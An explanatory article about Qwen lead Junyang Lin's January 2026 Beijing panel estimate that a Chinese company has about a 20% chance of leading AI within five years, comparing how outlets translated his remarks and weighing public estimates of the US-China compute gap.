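# Junyang Lin's January 2026 remarks on the US-China AI gap

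## Who Junyang Lin was and where he spoke

Junyang Lin is a Chinese AI researcher who until March 2026 led the technical work on Qwen, a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. On 10 January 2026 he took part in a panel discussion in Beijing, where the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin thought it unlikely, mainly because American companies had far more computing capacity. Journalists returned to his answer two months later, when he resigned from Alibaba.

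Lin (Lin Junyang in Chinese order) studied language before he worked in AI. On his GitHub page, he writes that he majored in linguistics and that readers can call him Justin. According to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), he took a first degree in English, specialised in foreign and applied linguistics at Peking University, and moved towards computer science during graduate school. In 2019 he joined Alibaba's research institute, the DAMO Academy, as an algorithm engineer. AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*, a conference biography, describes one of his early projects there, a system called KOBE that wrote product descriptions for the shopping site Taobao and tailored them to their likely readers.

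In late 2022, Alibaba moved DAMO's language and vision teams into its cloud division, formed a new unit, Tongyi Lab, and, according to Caixin, made Lin head of the Qwen project. Cheng, in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, also writes that Lin took over in 2022, after the previous technical head, Zhou Chang, had left. Caixin dates Zhou Chang's departure to 2024, so it is unclear how much of the project Lin ran alone in its early years. In 2025, Alibaba promoted Lin, at 32, to P10, one of its highest technical ranks.

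By then he was also the person researchers abroad associated with Qwen. He had co-written the technical reports on the original Qwen and Qwen3. In 2025 he gave invited talks at workshops at two leading machine-learning conferences: *Keynote Talk 2*, on the whole model family, at ICLR, and *Qwen3* at NeurIPS. He had just returned from the San Francisco Bay Area when he compared China with the United States in January 2026.

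Lin's authority had limits. Insiders told Caixin that Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, set the strategy of releasing models openly, although former team members quoted by Cheng give Lin and Zhou Chang a good share of the credit. Lin said on the panel that he could not comment directly on company strategy, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He knew firsthand what it took to build models at Alibaba with the machines his team had, but he was an informed outsider on how much computing capacity the two countries have in total.

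### Qwen

A language model such as Qwen is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it using a program that feeds it a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Lyon" the highest probability, the adjustment makes "Paris" a little more probable. Training repeats this across an enormous body of text.

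Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. When a shopper asks a Qwen-based assistant where a parcel is, the chips calculate a reply without changing the model's parameters. A company pays for a training run once, but its inference bill grows with every request.

Both need compute, meaning computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* has an English version of the keynote Lin gave on 10 January. In it, he recalled that in Qwen's early days the team did not have the resources to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. For a given amount of training text, the compute needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the team could run about four small experiments with the compute needed for one large one.

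A junior colleague then suggested publishing the small model. Lin did not see the point, since in 2023 a model of that size was almost useless. The colleague answered that many master's and doctoral students had no machines for anything bigger, and a small model would let them finish their experiments and graduate. Later, phone manufacturers told the team that 7 billion parameters was too many for a handset and 1.8 billion too few, and asked for something in between. Qwen gradually added sizes and languages in this way. Cheng counts more than 400 published models, from 500 million to 235 billion parameters, and a core team of slightly more than 100 people. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly has close to 2,000 in the equivalent group.

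Most of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters (also called weights), run them on their own machines and modify them. The Qwen models had about 300 million downloads by April 2025, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English version of an interview with Zhou Jingren. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the total had passed one billion and other developers had made more than 200,000 modified versions. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports more than three billion downloads for a six-month period ending in August, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's so far that year.

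Those last figures may not be directly comparable, because Rai attributes the Google and Meta counts to Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, while other Qwen totals combine several sites. One developer can also download the same model many times. Still, the lead is too large for counting methods to explain easily, so Lin spoke in January as the technical head of the world's most widely adopted open models. The question he faced was about which models are most capable, which is different from which are most widely adopted.

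### Why Alibaba gives models away

Alibaba makes money from Qwen through Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing capacity and software over the internet. A firm can download a Qwen model for free, adapt it with its own data and try it out. Once the resulting product has users, the firm needs a data centre to run it in, and Alibaba hopes to rent it that capacity. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said at a conference in Dubai in February 2026 that the model is open and the company earns from the training and inference that people do on its infrastructure.

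Zhou Jingren gave Pandaily two further reasons. He expected models to become a basic input to business, and free models spread faster. He also expected outside developers to supply ideas and find faults, and Cheng reported that early user feedback did speed up Qwen's development. Zhou argued that keeping models closed was riskier because open technology eventually at least catches up with closed technology, and he cited Spark, an open program for processing large amounts of data. The comparison is loose because an outside programmer can improve Spark's code directly, while few of the people who download a large model have the compute to train its successor.

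It is hard to say how much Alibaba earns from the strategy. Users can run an open model just as well on a competitor's servers, so they don't have to rent from Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, and its AI-related revenue more than doubled, but neither figure separates customers who came through the free models from those who would have come anyway.

Cheng describes closed flagship models at Alibaba alongside the open ones, and the company's choice of which models to open has changed over time. In August 2026, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Three months later, it launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

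The cloud business also determined whom the Qwen team worked for. TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026) notes that Tongyi Lab reported to Zhou Jingren. He was therefore responsible for both research on new models and the technology behind the cloud service. Zhou said the two had equal priority because nobody could separate them. Lin told the summit that much of his team's business was closely related to Alibaba Cloud's customers, who varied widely. Besides the well-known chat and coding models, the team supplied them with guardrails (filters that catch unwanted inputs and outputs) and embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning.

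Zhou explained that a cloud company guarantees short delays to some customers and high volume at low cost to others, along with stability and security for all. These customers hold the company to its guarantees, so it cannot choose whom to serve at busy hours or let the quality slip. A researcher who wants the same chips for an experiment has no comparable guarantee.

### The AGI-Next summit

Lin spoke at the AGI-Next Frontier Summit on Saturday 10 January 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. ChinaTalk names Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu as joint hosts, while The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* names a Tsinghua laboratory, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Foundation Models. Tang Jie, who convened the summit, had been at Tsinghua for about twenty years and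 was the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu. The company grew out of the university's research in 2019 and makes the GLM models.

Tang and Lin both gave keynotes and then joined the panel, which Li Guangmi moderated. The other panelists were Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Yao Shunyu, who took part remotely. Yang Qiang is known for federated learning, which lets several institutions train a model together without pooling their private data. Yao had worked at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and was making his first public appearance as a senior AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, gave a keynote but did not sit on the panel. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI startup, did not send a representative.

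Two days before Lin spoke, Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. It raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), and its shares rose more than 12% on the first day, according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026). Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports that the company set aside 70% of the proceeds for research and development. Its competitor MiniMax listed on Friday and raised US$619 million, according to SpaceDaily's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). The American competitors OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet announced listings.

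One would expect optimism from such a gathering, and Tang in particular had new shareholders to please, so the day's gloomier statements are more credible than they would be from a company's critics. The speakers still had an interest in making them, because people who build models in China have good reason to want more chips and capital, and Li ended the panel by calling for both.

Over the afternoon, the panellists discussed how AI companies were starting to specialise, what the next big research idea might be, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Two of their examples help explain terms that are central to the argument about China and the United States.

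Tang said that universities had fallen behind industry, and that companies had once had ten thousand GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) where a university had one or none. Ten thousand to one is a gap of four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Tang thought the gap might since have shrunk to about one order of magnitude.

Yao illustrated the value of having the best model with an engineer who has ten tasks a day. A top model completes eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six. The weaker model's disadvantage is greater than the difference in completed tasks, because the engineer does not know in advance which answers are wrong and has to check them all. Businesses will therefore pay a good deal extra for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. In his keynote, Lin mentioned SWE-bench, a test in which a model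 has to repair faults in real software projects. In July 2025 his team had thought scores of 67 and 69 were pretty good, but six months later other models were above 75.

Opinion about the gap between Chinese models and that frontier had changed a great deal in a year. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed about as well as its American competitors, and by the end of the year Chinese models held nearly all of the top five places among open models in one widely used ranking, according to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026). Investors were enthusiastic, The Standard reported that month, even though US export controls kept the most advanced chips out of China.

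Tang argued in his keynote that the gap between American and Chinese models might still be widening, although some people now thought the Chinese models had overtaken the American ones. The strongest American models were mostly closed, so a lead among open models was little evidence of how Chinese models compared with them. Li made the future of Chinese AI the panel's fourth and last topic, and asked Yao about it first, then Lin.

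## What Lin said and how it was reported

Li asked how likely China was to take the lead in three to five years, and what it needed to go from follower to leader. Yao thought the probability was "quite high". Lin was much less hopeful. Reporters translated his answer from Chinese in several ways.

According to ChinaTalk's transcript, Lin began by calling this "a dangerous question", because speakers at such events are not supposed to pour cold water on everything. He put off giving a probability and described some differences he had noticed between the two countries.

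Lin first said that total American compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times. He did not explain how he had arrived at that range. He then said that OpenAI and other American labs put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while on his side "just fulfilling delivery requirements" took up the vast majority. By delivery he meant meeting existing obligations to customers and products. If Lin was right on both points, the gap in research compute is even wider than the gap in total compute, because Chinese labs have less compute and a smaller share of it left for research.

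When Lin talked about delivery, he could have meant "us" to refer to Chinese labs in general or to his own team at Alibaba. He had direct knowledge only of Alibaba. Tang seems to have understood it in the narrower sense, since he later brought up Lin's delivery work as one person's situation.

Lin then asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, which he called a long-standing question. He and his colleagues sometimes felt that rich labs wasted GPUs training things that turned out not to be useful. Poor labs have to fit their algorithms closely to their machines, which rich labs have little incentive to do. He also wondered whether a future model and its chip could be designed together, and regretted that Alibaba had missed a chance to try this in 2021.

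Lin finished by talking about risk. He said wealthy Americans had invested in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and some fatal accidents. He believed wealthy people in China would have preferred something safer. But many members of his team were born after 2000, and he felt people were becoming more willing to take risks. He said innovation might follow if the business environment improved, adding, "The probability isn't very large, but it is real."

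Lin still hadn't given a number, so Li asked for one. Lin checked that Li wanted a percentage, then said 20%, which he called already very optimistic. In ChinaTalk's translation, he explains that many "historical factors" are at play. In Geopolitechs's version, he refers more specifically to America's historical head start.

Lin's 20% figure is best treated as an informed person's rough judgement. He gave it only when Li pressed him, after he had given his reasons, and he did not calculate it from the compute gap or anything else he had described.

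Geopolitechs also includes a follow-up question that ChinaTalk's abridged version leaves out. Li asked Lin whether the widening compute gap frightened him. Lin replied that people in this field could not let themselves be afraid, and that he could accept not being the best in the world if his models solved real problems and created value for society. He did not dispute Li's premise that the gap was widening, but he had described only its size and had not said whether it was growing.

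### "20%" or "below 20%"

The English transcripts come from at least two Chinese texts. ChinaTalk translated a 40-page text published by Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology account, and cut about half of it. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) uses a text prepared by another Chinese outlet, Quantum Bit, and its English reads like a machine translation. Geopolitechs does not name its source, and its version is smoother and more condensed than the other two.

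Most English-speaking readers learned of the remarks from news reports. Liu wrote about them for CNN some weeks after the summit, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Business Today's *'Stretched thin'* (2026) repeats the main points of a Bloomberg report. TechCentral, a South African news site, published a Reuters story by Laurie Chen, and GDN Online ran the same text.

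| Version | Lin's probability | The state of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | "20%", "already very optimistic" | "relatively constrained" |
| Geopolitechs | "20%", which he considers optimistic | "barely keeping up with daily delivery" |
| Wallstreetcn | "about 20%", "already very optimistic" | "relatively constrained" |
| Liu, for CNN | "Below 20 percent", "already very optimistic" | "relatively stretched thin" |
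| Business Today, from Bloomberg | less than 20% | "stretched thin" |
| TechCentral, from Reuters | not given | "relatively strapped for cash" |

The Cyber Zen Heart and Quantum Bit texts both give the figure as 20% or about 20%, but Liu includes "below" in a direct quotation, and Bloomberg also reported a figure under 20%. Perhaps the reporters worked from a recording and the transcript editors dropped a word, or perhaps the reporters combined the number with Lin's next remark.

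The choice makes little difference to what he meant. Lin called 20% very optimistic immediately after giving it, so he was offering it as the high end of a range. "20% or less" fits all the versions, and no outcome by 2031 could show whether 20% or 15% was the better estimate.

More importantly, Bloomberg's wording includes a condition that is not in the transcripts of Li's question. According to Business Today, Bloomberg described Lin's figure as the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging leaders such as OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". A Chinese company that became the most advanced in the world by making many small improvements, or because its American competitors stumbled, would count under the question Lin answered but not under Bloomberg's version.

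Wallstreetcn's editors went further in the summary above their transcript. They wrote that several speakers had put China's chance of leading the next paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI) at no more than 20%, and they presented this as an industry consensus. In the transcript, Lin is the only panellist who gives a number, and he is estimating the chance that the most advanced company will be Chinese. The editors seem to have combined his figure with Yao's doubts about China leading a new paradigm.

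### A shortage of chips, not of cash

"Strapped for cash" differs from the other translations and is almost certainly wrong. Lin had just compared the two countries' compute, and he went on to say that delivery used up most of the compute on his side. Even the Reuters version has delivery consuming "the majority of our computer infrastructure". When he talked about rich and poor labs a moment later, he said the rich ones wasted GPUs.

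The mistake is understandable because Chinese has expressions for being short of something that can refer to money or to resources in general, and Lin may well have used one. The translators also had trouble with "compute" as a noun, which is mostly AI jargon. Reuters used "computer infrastructure", and in Wallstreetcn's version Lin compares the number of computers in each country.

A shortage of cash and a shortage of chips have different remedies. Investors can help a company that lacks cash, but a company with enough money may still be unable to buy the chips it needs, because US export controls bar Chinese companies from the best ones. Chinese chips do not make up the shortfall. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, told Liu that the developers "can't get the volume", since American restrictions also limit how many chips Chinese manufacturers can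 make.

Some Chinese AI startups are short of money. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, told Liu that many were rushing to go public because they were burning through cash. Liu gives Zhipu and MiniMax as examples, and adds that Chinese startups have fewer potential investors than American startups do. But Lin worked at one of China's largest technology companies, not a startup.

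Lin did not mention export controls in his answer, but Business Today's headline presents him as explaining why they give America an edge. In all three transcripts, he describes the compute gap without blaming US policy. The closest he comes is a reference to Yao's point about chipmaking machines. The controls obviously help explain the gap, but the reporters made that connection themselves.

Reuters also made Lin sound more confident about the benefits of scarcity. In TechCentral's copy, he said that limited resources had spurred Chinese researchers to innovate, particularly by designing algorithms and hardware together so that large models could run on cheap machines. In the transcripts, he says that scarcity makes such optimisation necessary, but he leaves open whether it will lead to real innovation. He describes designing a model and its chip together as an opportunity that Alibaba missed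 and that might come again.

Tang thought Lin's answer also pointed to a shortage of time. According to ChinaTalk, he said that Lin was "still tied up with delivery work", and that a better environment would give talented people who take risks more time for real innovation. He thought the government might be able to help. Wallstreetcn's version is similar, but in Geopolitechs's version compute is tied up in delivery. If Tang understood Lin correctly, customers were taking up researchers' time as well as their chips, so buying more chips would solve only part of the problem.

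### What the other panellists expected

Yao based his optimism on China's record in other industries. He said that once somebody makes a discovery, China can reproduce it very quickly and often does better in specific areas, as it had in manufacturing and electric vehicles. He then listed several obstacles.

One was hardware. China had plenty of electricity and good infrastructure, but its capacity to make chips was limited, especially by a lack of advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Reuters added that China had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine, but that the prototype had not yet made a working chip and might not do so until 2030. Yao also thought the software needed to use Chinese chips was a bottleneck.

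Another was the business market. American companies are more willing to pay for AI that makes their employees productive, so many of the best products for businesses start in the United States. Yao said building such products for China alone was very difficult, so many Chinese teams looked for customers abroad.

Yao thought the most important obstacle was a shortage of people willing to take very risky bets. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, is hard, he said, but everyone knows it works, so a capable Chinese team can figure it out within months. Nobody yet knows how to give a model long-term memory or make it learn continually, or whether either can be done, and fewer people in China want to work on problems like these. He thought much of the difference might simply be a matter of time, since by his account OpenAI had started this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023.

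Yao's "quite high" therefore came with large conditions. Earlier in the panel, according to Geopolitechs, Li had asked him which company would lead a new paradigm if one appeared by 2027, and he thought OpenAI was the most likely. His two answers are consistent if a Chinese company can become the most advanced by improving on other people's discoveries, but they are hard to reconcile if new discoveries decide the lead.

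Yao and Lin both used electric cars as an example, but they had different stages of the industry in mind. Lin was thinking of the Americans who paid for the early, dangerous cars, and Yao of the Chinese manufacturers who later made good ones. Both thought China was better at the later stage. They also agreed that chips and a reluctance to take risks were holding China back. They disagreed about how likely China was to overcome these problems within five years, and neither offered a calculation that would settle the question.

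Yang Qiang spoke after Lin and compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese applications such as WeChat became world leaders. He was most hopeful about consumer products, where many different ideas can flourish. He expected products for businesses to catch up quickly as well, though companies' unwillingness to pay and their internal cultures might slow them down. He recommended learning from Palantir, an American company that adapts general software to each client's needs. His forecast was mostly about products, and a company can make the world's most popular AI application without having the most capable model.

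Tang accepted that China was behind in research, particularly in companies' AI labs. He saw hope in a younger generation that dared to take risks, naming Lin and Yao as examples, and thought the business environment was gradually improving. He said that if Chinese researchers persisted, "maybe the ones who make it to the end will be us," but he gave no probability.

### Leading, catching up and narrowing the gap

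Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from conflating three claims: that a Chinese company might become the most advanced in the world, that Chinese companies might catch up with the American leaders, and that the gap might only narrow. Li asked Lin only about the first.

Suppose the best Chinese models are twelve months behind the best American ones. If the lag falls to four months, China has narrowed the gap a great deal but has not caught up. If it falls to zero, China has caught up, but no Chinese company is ahead. China has to narrow the gap before it can catch up, and catch up before it can lead, so leading cannot be more probable than catching up, and catching up cannot be more probable than narrowing the gap. Someone could consistently put the chance of narrowing the gap at 90%, of catching up at 50% and of leading at 20%.

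Lin's answer thus reveals little about how he expected the gap to change. Reports often suggested otherwise. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) presents the discussion as a warning that China has only a slim chance of catching up. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives Lin's figure as the chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic, which is close to the original question. But it also reports that Yao considered three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up. The three to five years came from Li's question, and Yao had answered that a Chinese company was quite likely to be leading by then, which is a much bolder claim than catching up.

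On 11 January, the day after the panel, headlines gave opposite accounts of which way the gap was moving. Semafor's headline said the American lead was widening, while TechCentral ran the Reuters story under the headline "China is closing in on US tech lead despite constraints".

Both headlines were stronger than anything the panellists had said. The claim of a widening lead comes from Tang's keynote, in which he said only that the gap might be widening. Geopolitechs quotes him even more cautiously, as saying that it may not have narrowed. The Reuters story opens with the researchers saying that China can narrow the gap, but its headline describes this as already happening.

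The reports also emphasized different speakers. Reuters put Yao near the top of its story, quoted Lin on compute and left out his 20% figure. Business Today, following Bloomberg, led with that figure and added that colleagues at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly held similar views. Semafor likewise grouped Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu together as pessimists. That is roughly fair to Tang of Zhipu, but Yao, who represented Tencent, had given the panel's most optimistic answer. eWeek's headline two days later, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), is closer to the general mood, since even Yao listed many obstacles.

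### Whether the speakers were lobbying for chips

Semafor also reported that an unnamed analyst of Chinese technology suspected the speakers of trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful American AI chip.

The idea made sense at the time. President Trump had approved exports of the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, so the Chinese government now had to decide whether Chinese companies could buy it. Triolo told Liu that these companies needed advanced chips soon, but that the government also wanted the country to stop depending on foreign ones. A company hoping to influence the decision would want officials to hear that Chinese labs were falling behind for lack of compute. Lin and Tang said roughly that at a public event in Beijing, and Tang asked for the government's help. Alibaba and Tencent also stood to gain. According to Liu, Reuters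 later reported that Beijing had given both companies, along with DeepSeek and ByteDance, conditional approval to buy some H200s.

The transcripts give the theory much less support. None of the panellists mentioned Nvidia or the H200 when they discussed China's prospects. Yao, whose company wanted the chips, called a Chinese lead quite likely and emphasised the need for better chipmaking machines. That is an argument for making chips in China rather than importing them. Tang wanted talented researchers to have more time for innovation. Lin complained about a lack of compute, but he was answering a question he had called dangerous, and he gave the number only after Li asked again.

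The timing also counts against the theory. Semafor reported in the same article that China was already poised to approve the imports, so there was less to gain from a public appeal. The later approvals are weak evidence for or against it, because Beijing seems to have been moving towards them before the panel met.

The analyst could still be partly right. The speakers could have answered honestly while hoping that officials were listening, and everyone on the panel who built models would have benefited from more chips. But the unnamed analyst's suggestion is the only evidence that they planned a campaign, and Yao's answer doesn't fit that explanation well. Even if Lin was lobbying, his description of the compute gap could still be accurate, and other people have independently counted chips and data centres in both countries.

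## How much less compute Chinese companies have

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to the best public estimates. Lin's range of 10 to 100 times was therefore too high for the two countries' totals, though the lower end was not far off. His range is more accurate for large data centres, chip production and training runs, which probably matter more to someone who builds models.

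### Counting the chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. Researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. For its *AI Chip Owners* database, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, multiplies the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100, measured in simple calculations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Each Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, counts as about 0.76 H100-equivalents.

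Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It combines customs records with an estimate of what China makes for itself. Researchers can use the records to see where most advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory joins the processor to its memory.

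*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its share was still rising. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a much smaller share of compute, because it relied on weaker chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%, a ratio of about five to one. That study counted large installations rather than chips, so the difference between 15% and 10% doesn't necessarily mean that China's share fell.

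Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Hidden shipments of restricted chips would explain the discrepancy. In a broader estimate for Epoch AI, Juniewicz estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

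China would then have had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which also draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the number sold worldwide since 2022 at about 20 million. If the United States has 72% of those, it has about nine times as much compute as China at the low end of the smuggling estimate and five times as much at the high end.

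The newsletter SemiAnalysis suggests a figure above the median. Its article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. An H100 and its supporting equipment need very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so this would be equivalent to about a million H100s, although some of the chips may have arrived after 2025.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also adds up the supply of chips. A companion article estimates how much compute Chinese companies need for what they are doing, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is almost the same as the supply count, and the two writers did not compare numbers until both had finished. The demand estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, as its writer says, and both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. But 2.8 million would still leave the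 United States about five times ahead.

H100-equivalents also measure some kinds of work better than others. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after American rules tightened in October 2023, and it has only about 15% of the calculating speed of its contemporary, the H200. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference, or running models. China's disadvantage is therefore smaller than the totals suggest for inference, and larger for training.

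### What individual companies have

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They rent much of it to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a comparison of AI labs has to count all the compute each lab uses, including what it rents.

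Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined at the end of 2025. Anthropic had much less than OpenAI but probably more than 1 million. If so, one American startup had at least half as much compute as all of China, where Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and many smaller companies had to share the total.

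There are no equally good public estimates for individual Chinese labs. If OpenAI used 2 million H100-equivalents, a Chinese lab with 200,000, or a tenth of China's total, would have a tenth as much compute as OpenAI, and a lab with 20,000 would have a hundredth. The largest Chinese companies are probably nearer the first case, and some startups may well be nearer the second. Lin's range is reasonable for labs, although he was talking about national totals.

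### Two large data centres

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. Then they used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

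Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

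The two sites are closer in power than in compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's operating computers at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, less than six times as much. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt because its chips are more efficient.

China can make up for some of this inefficiency with electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. But power is useful only if there are chips to run on it. Epoch AI expects Horinger to double its power use to 351 megawatts by early 2028, but to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents.

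### Training runs

The largest training run a lab can carry out is harder to compare, because developers rarely publish the details of their newest models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts each country's share of known training compute each year, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. However, the chart includes only models with compute estimates, and it adds up each country's models instead of comparing the largest ones.

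It is possible to make a rough comparison for 2025. Training a language model takes about six calculations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The largest of the original open Qwen3 models uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time, and Lin's team trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. That works out to about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released the same year, took about 5 × 10²⁶, about 100 times as many.

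One leading American training run used a hundred times as much compute as one leading Qwen run. This gap doesn't show how much compute each company could have used, since Alibaba made larger models than this Qwen model, and a lab may choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. The comparison is also too old to show how large the gap was at the end of 2026.

### What the companies spend

The gap is smaller when measured by capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports these 2026 plans for American companies: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

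Tencent spent 166.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is $24 billion, or $32 billion over a full year at the same pace. One estimate of ByteDance's spending for the year is 450 billion yuan, about $64 billion. Amazon would therefore spend about seven times as much as Tencent but less than four times as much as ByteDance. These ratios are rough because the totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

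Chinese companies also have less AI revenue to pay for new chips. According to Epoch AI, six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Even with equal spending, a company buying Huawei chips would get less compute than one buying Nvidia chips. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, by Venkat Somala of Epoch AI, compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's new Ascend 950DT. The B300 costs about $40,000 and can do 13.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second. The 950DT can do 2 quadrillion, and Somala assumes it costs around $20,000 because Huawei has not published a price. At these prices, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much calculating speed from Nvidia as from Huawei.

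Amazon's budget is 3.4 times ByteDance's. If Amazon spent all of it on the B300 and ByteDance spent its whole budget on the 950DT, Amazon would get nearly 12 times as much compute. Neither company will do this, and Nvidia's chip compares less favourably on memory bandwidth. The two chips move about the same amount of data per dollar, and the speed of moving data often limits how fast a model writes an answer. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so customers usually get more of the advertised speed from its chips.

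| Measure | American side | Chinese side | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% of world total | 10% of world total | 7 |
| Compute in a very large data centre (Cottier and Bye) | Colossus 2: 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Horinger: 81,000 | 14 |
| Power of the same data centres (Epoch AI) | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts | 6 |
| Capital expenditure, 2026 | Amazon: $220 billion | ByteDance: $64 billion | 3.4 |
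| One large training run, 2025 | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ calculations | Qwen3: 5 × 10²⁴ | 100 |
| Chip output, 2026 (Epoch AI) | Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei: 880,000 | 26 |

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in chip output indicates how far behind Chinese labs would fall if they had to rely on Huawei. It does not measure the current gap in compute between US and Chinese labs, because Nvidia sells to customers in many countries and Chinese companies get some of their compute from foreign chips.

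### The export controls and the H200

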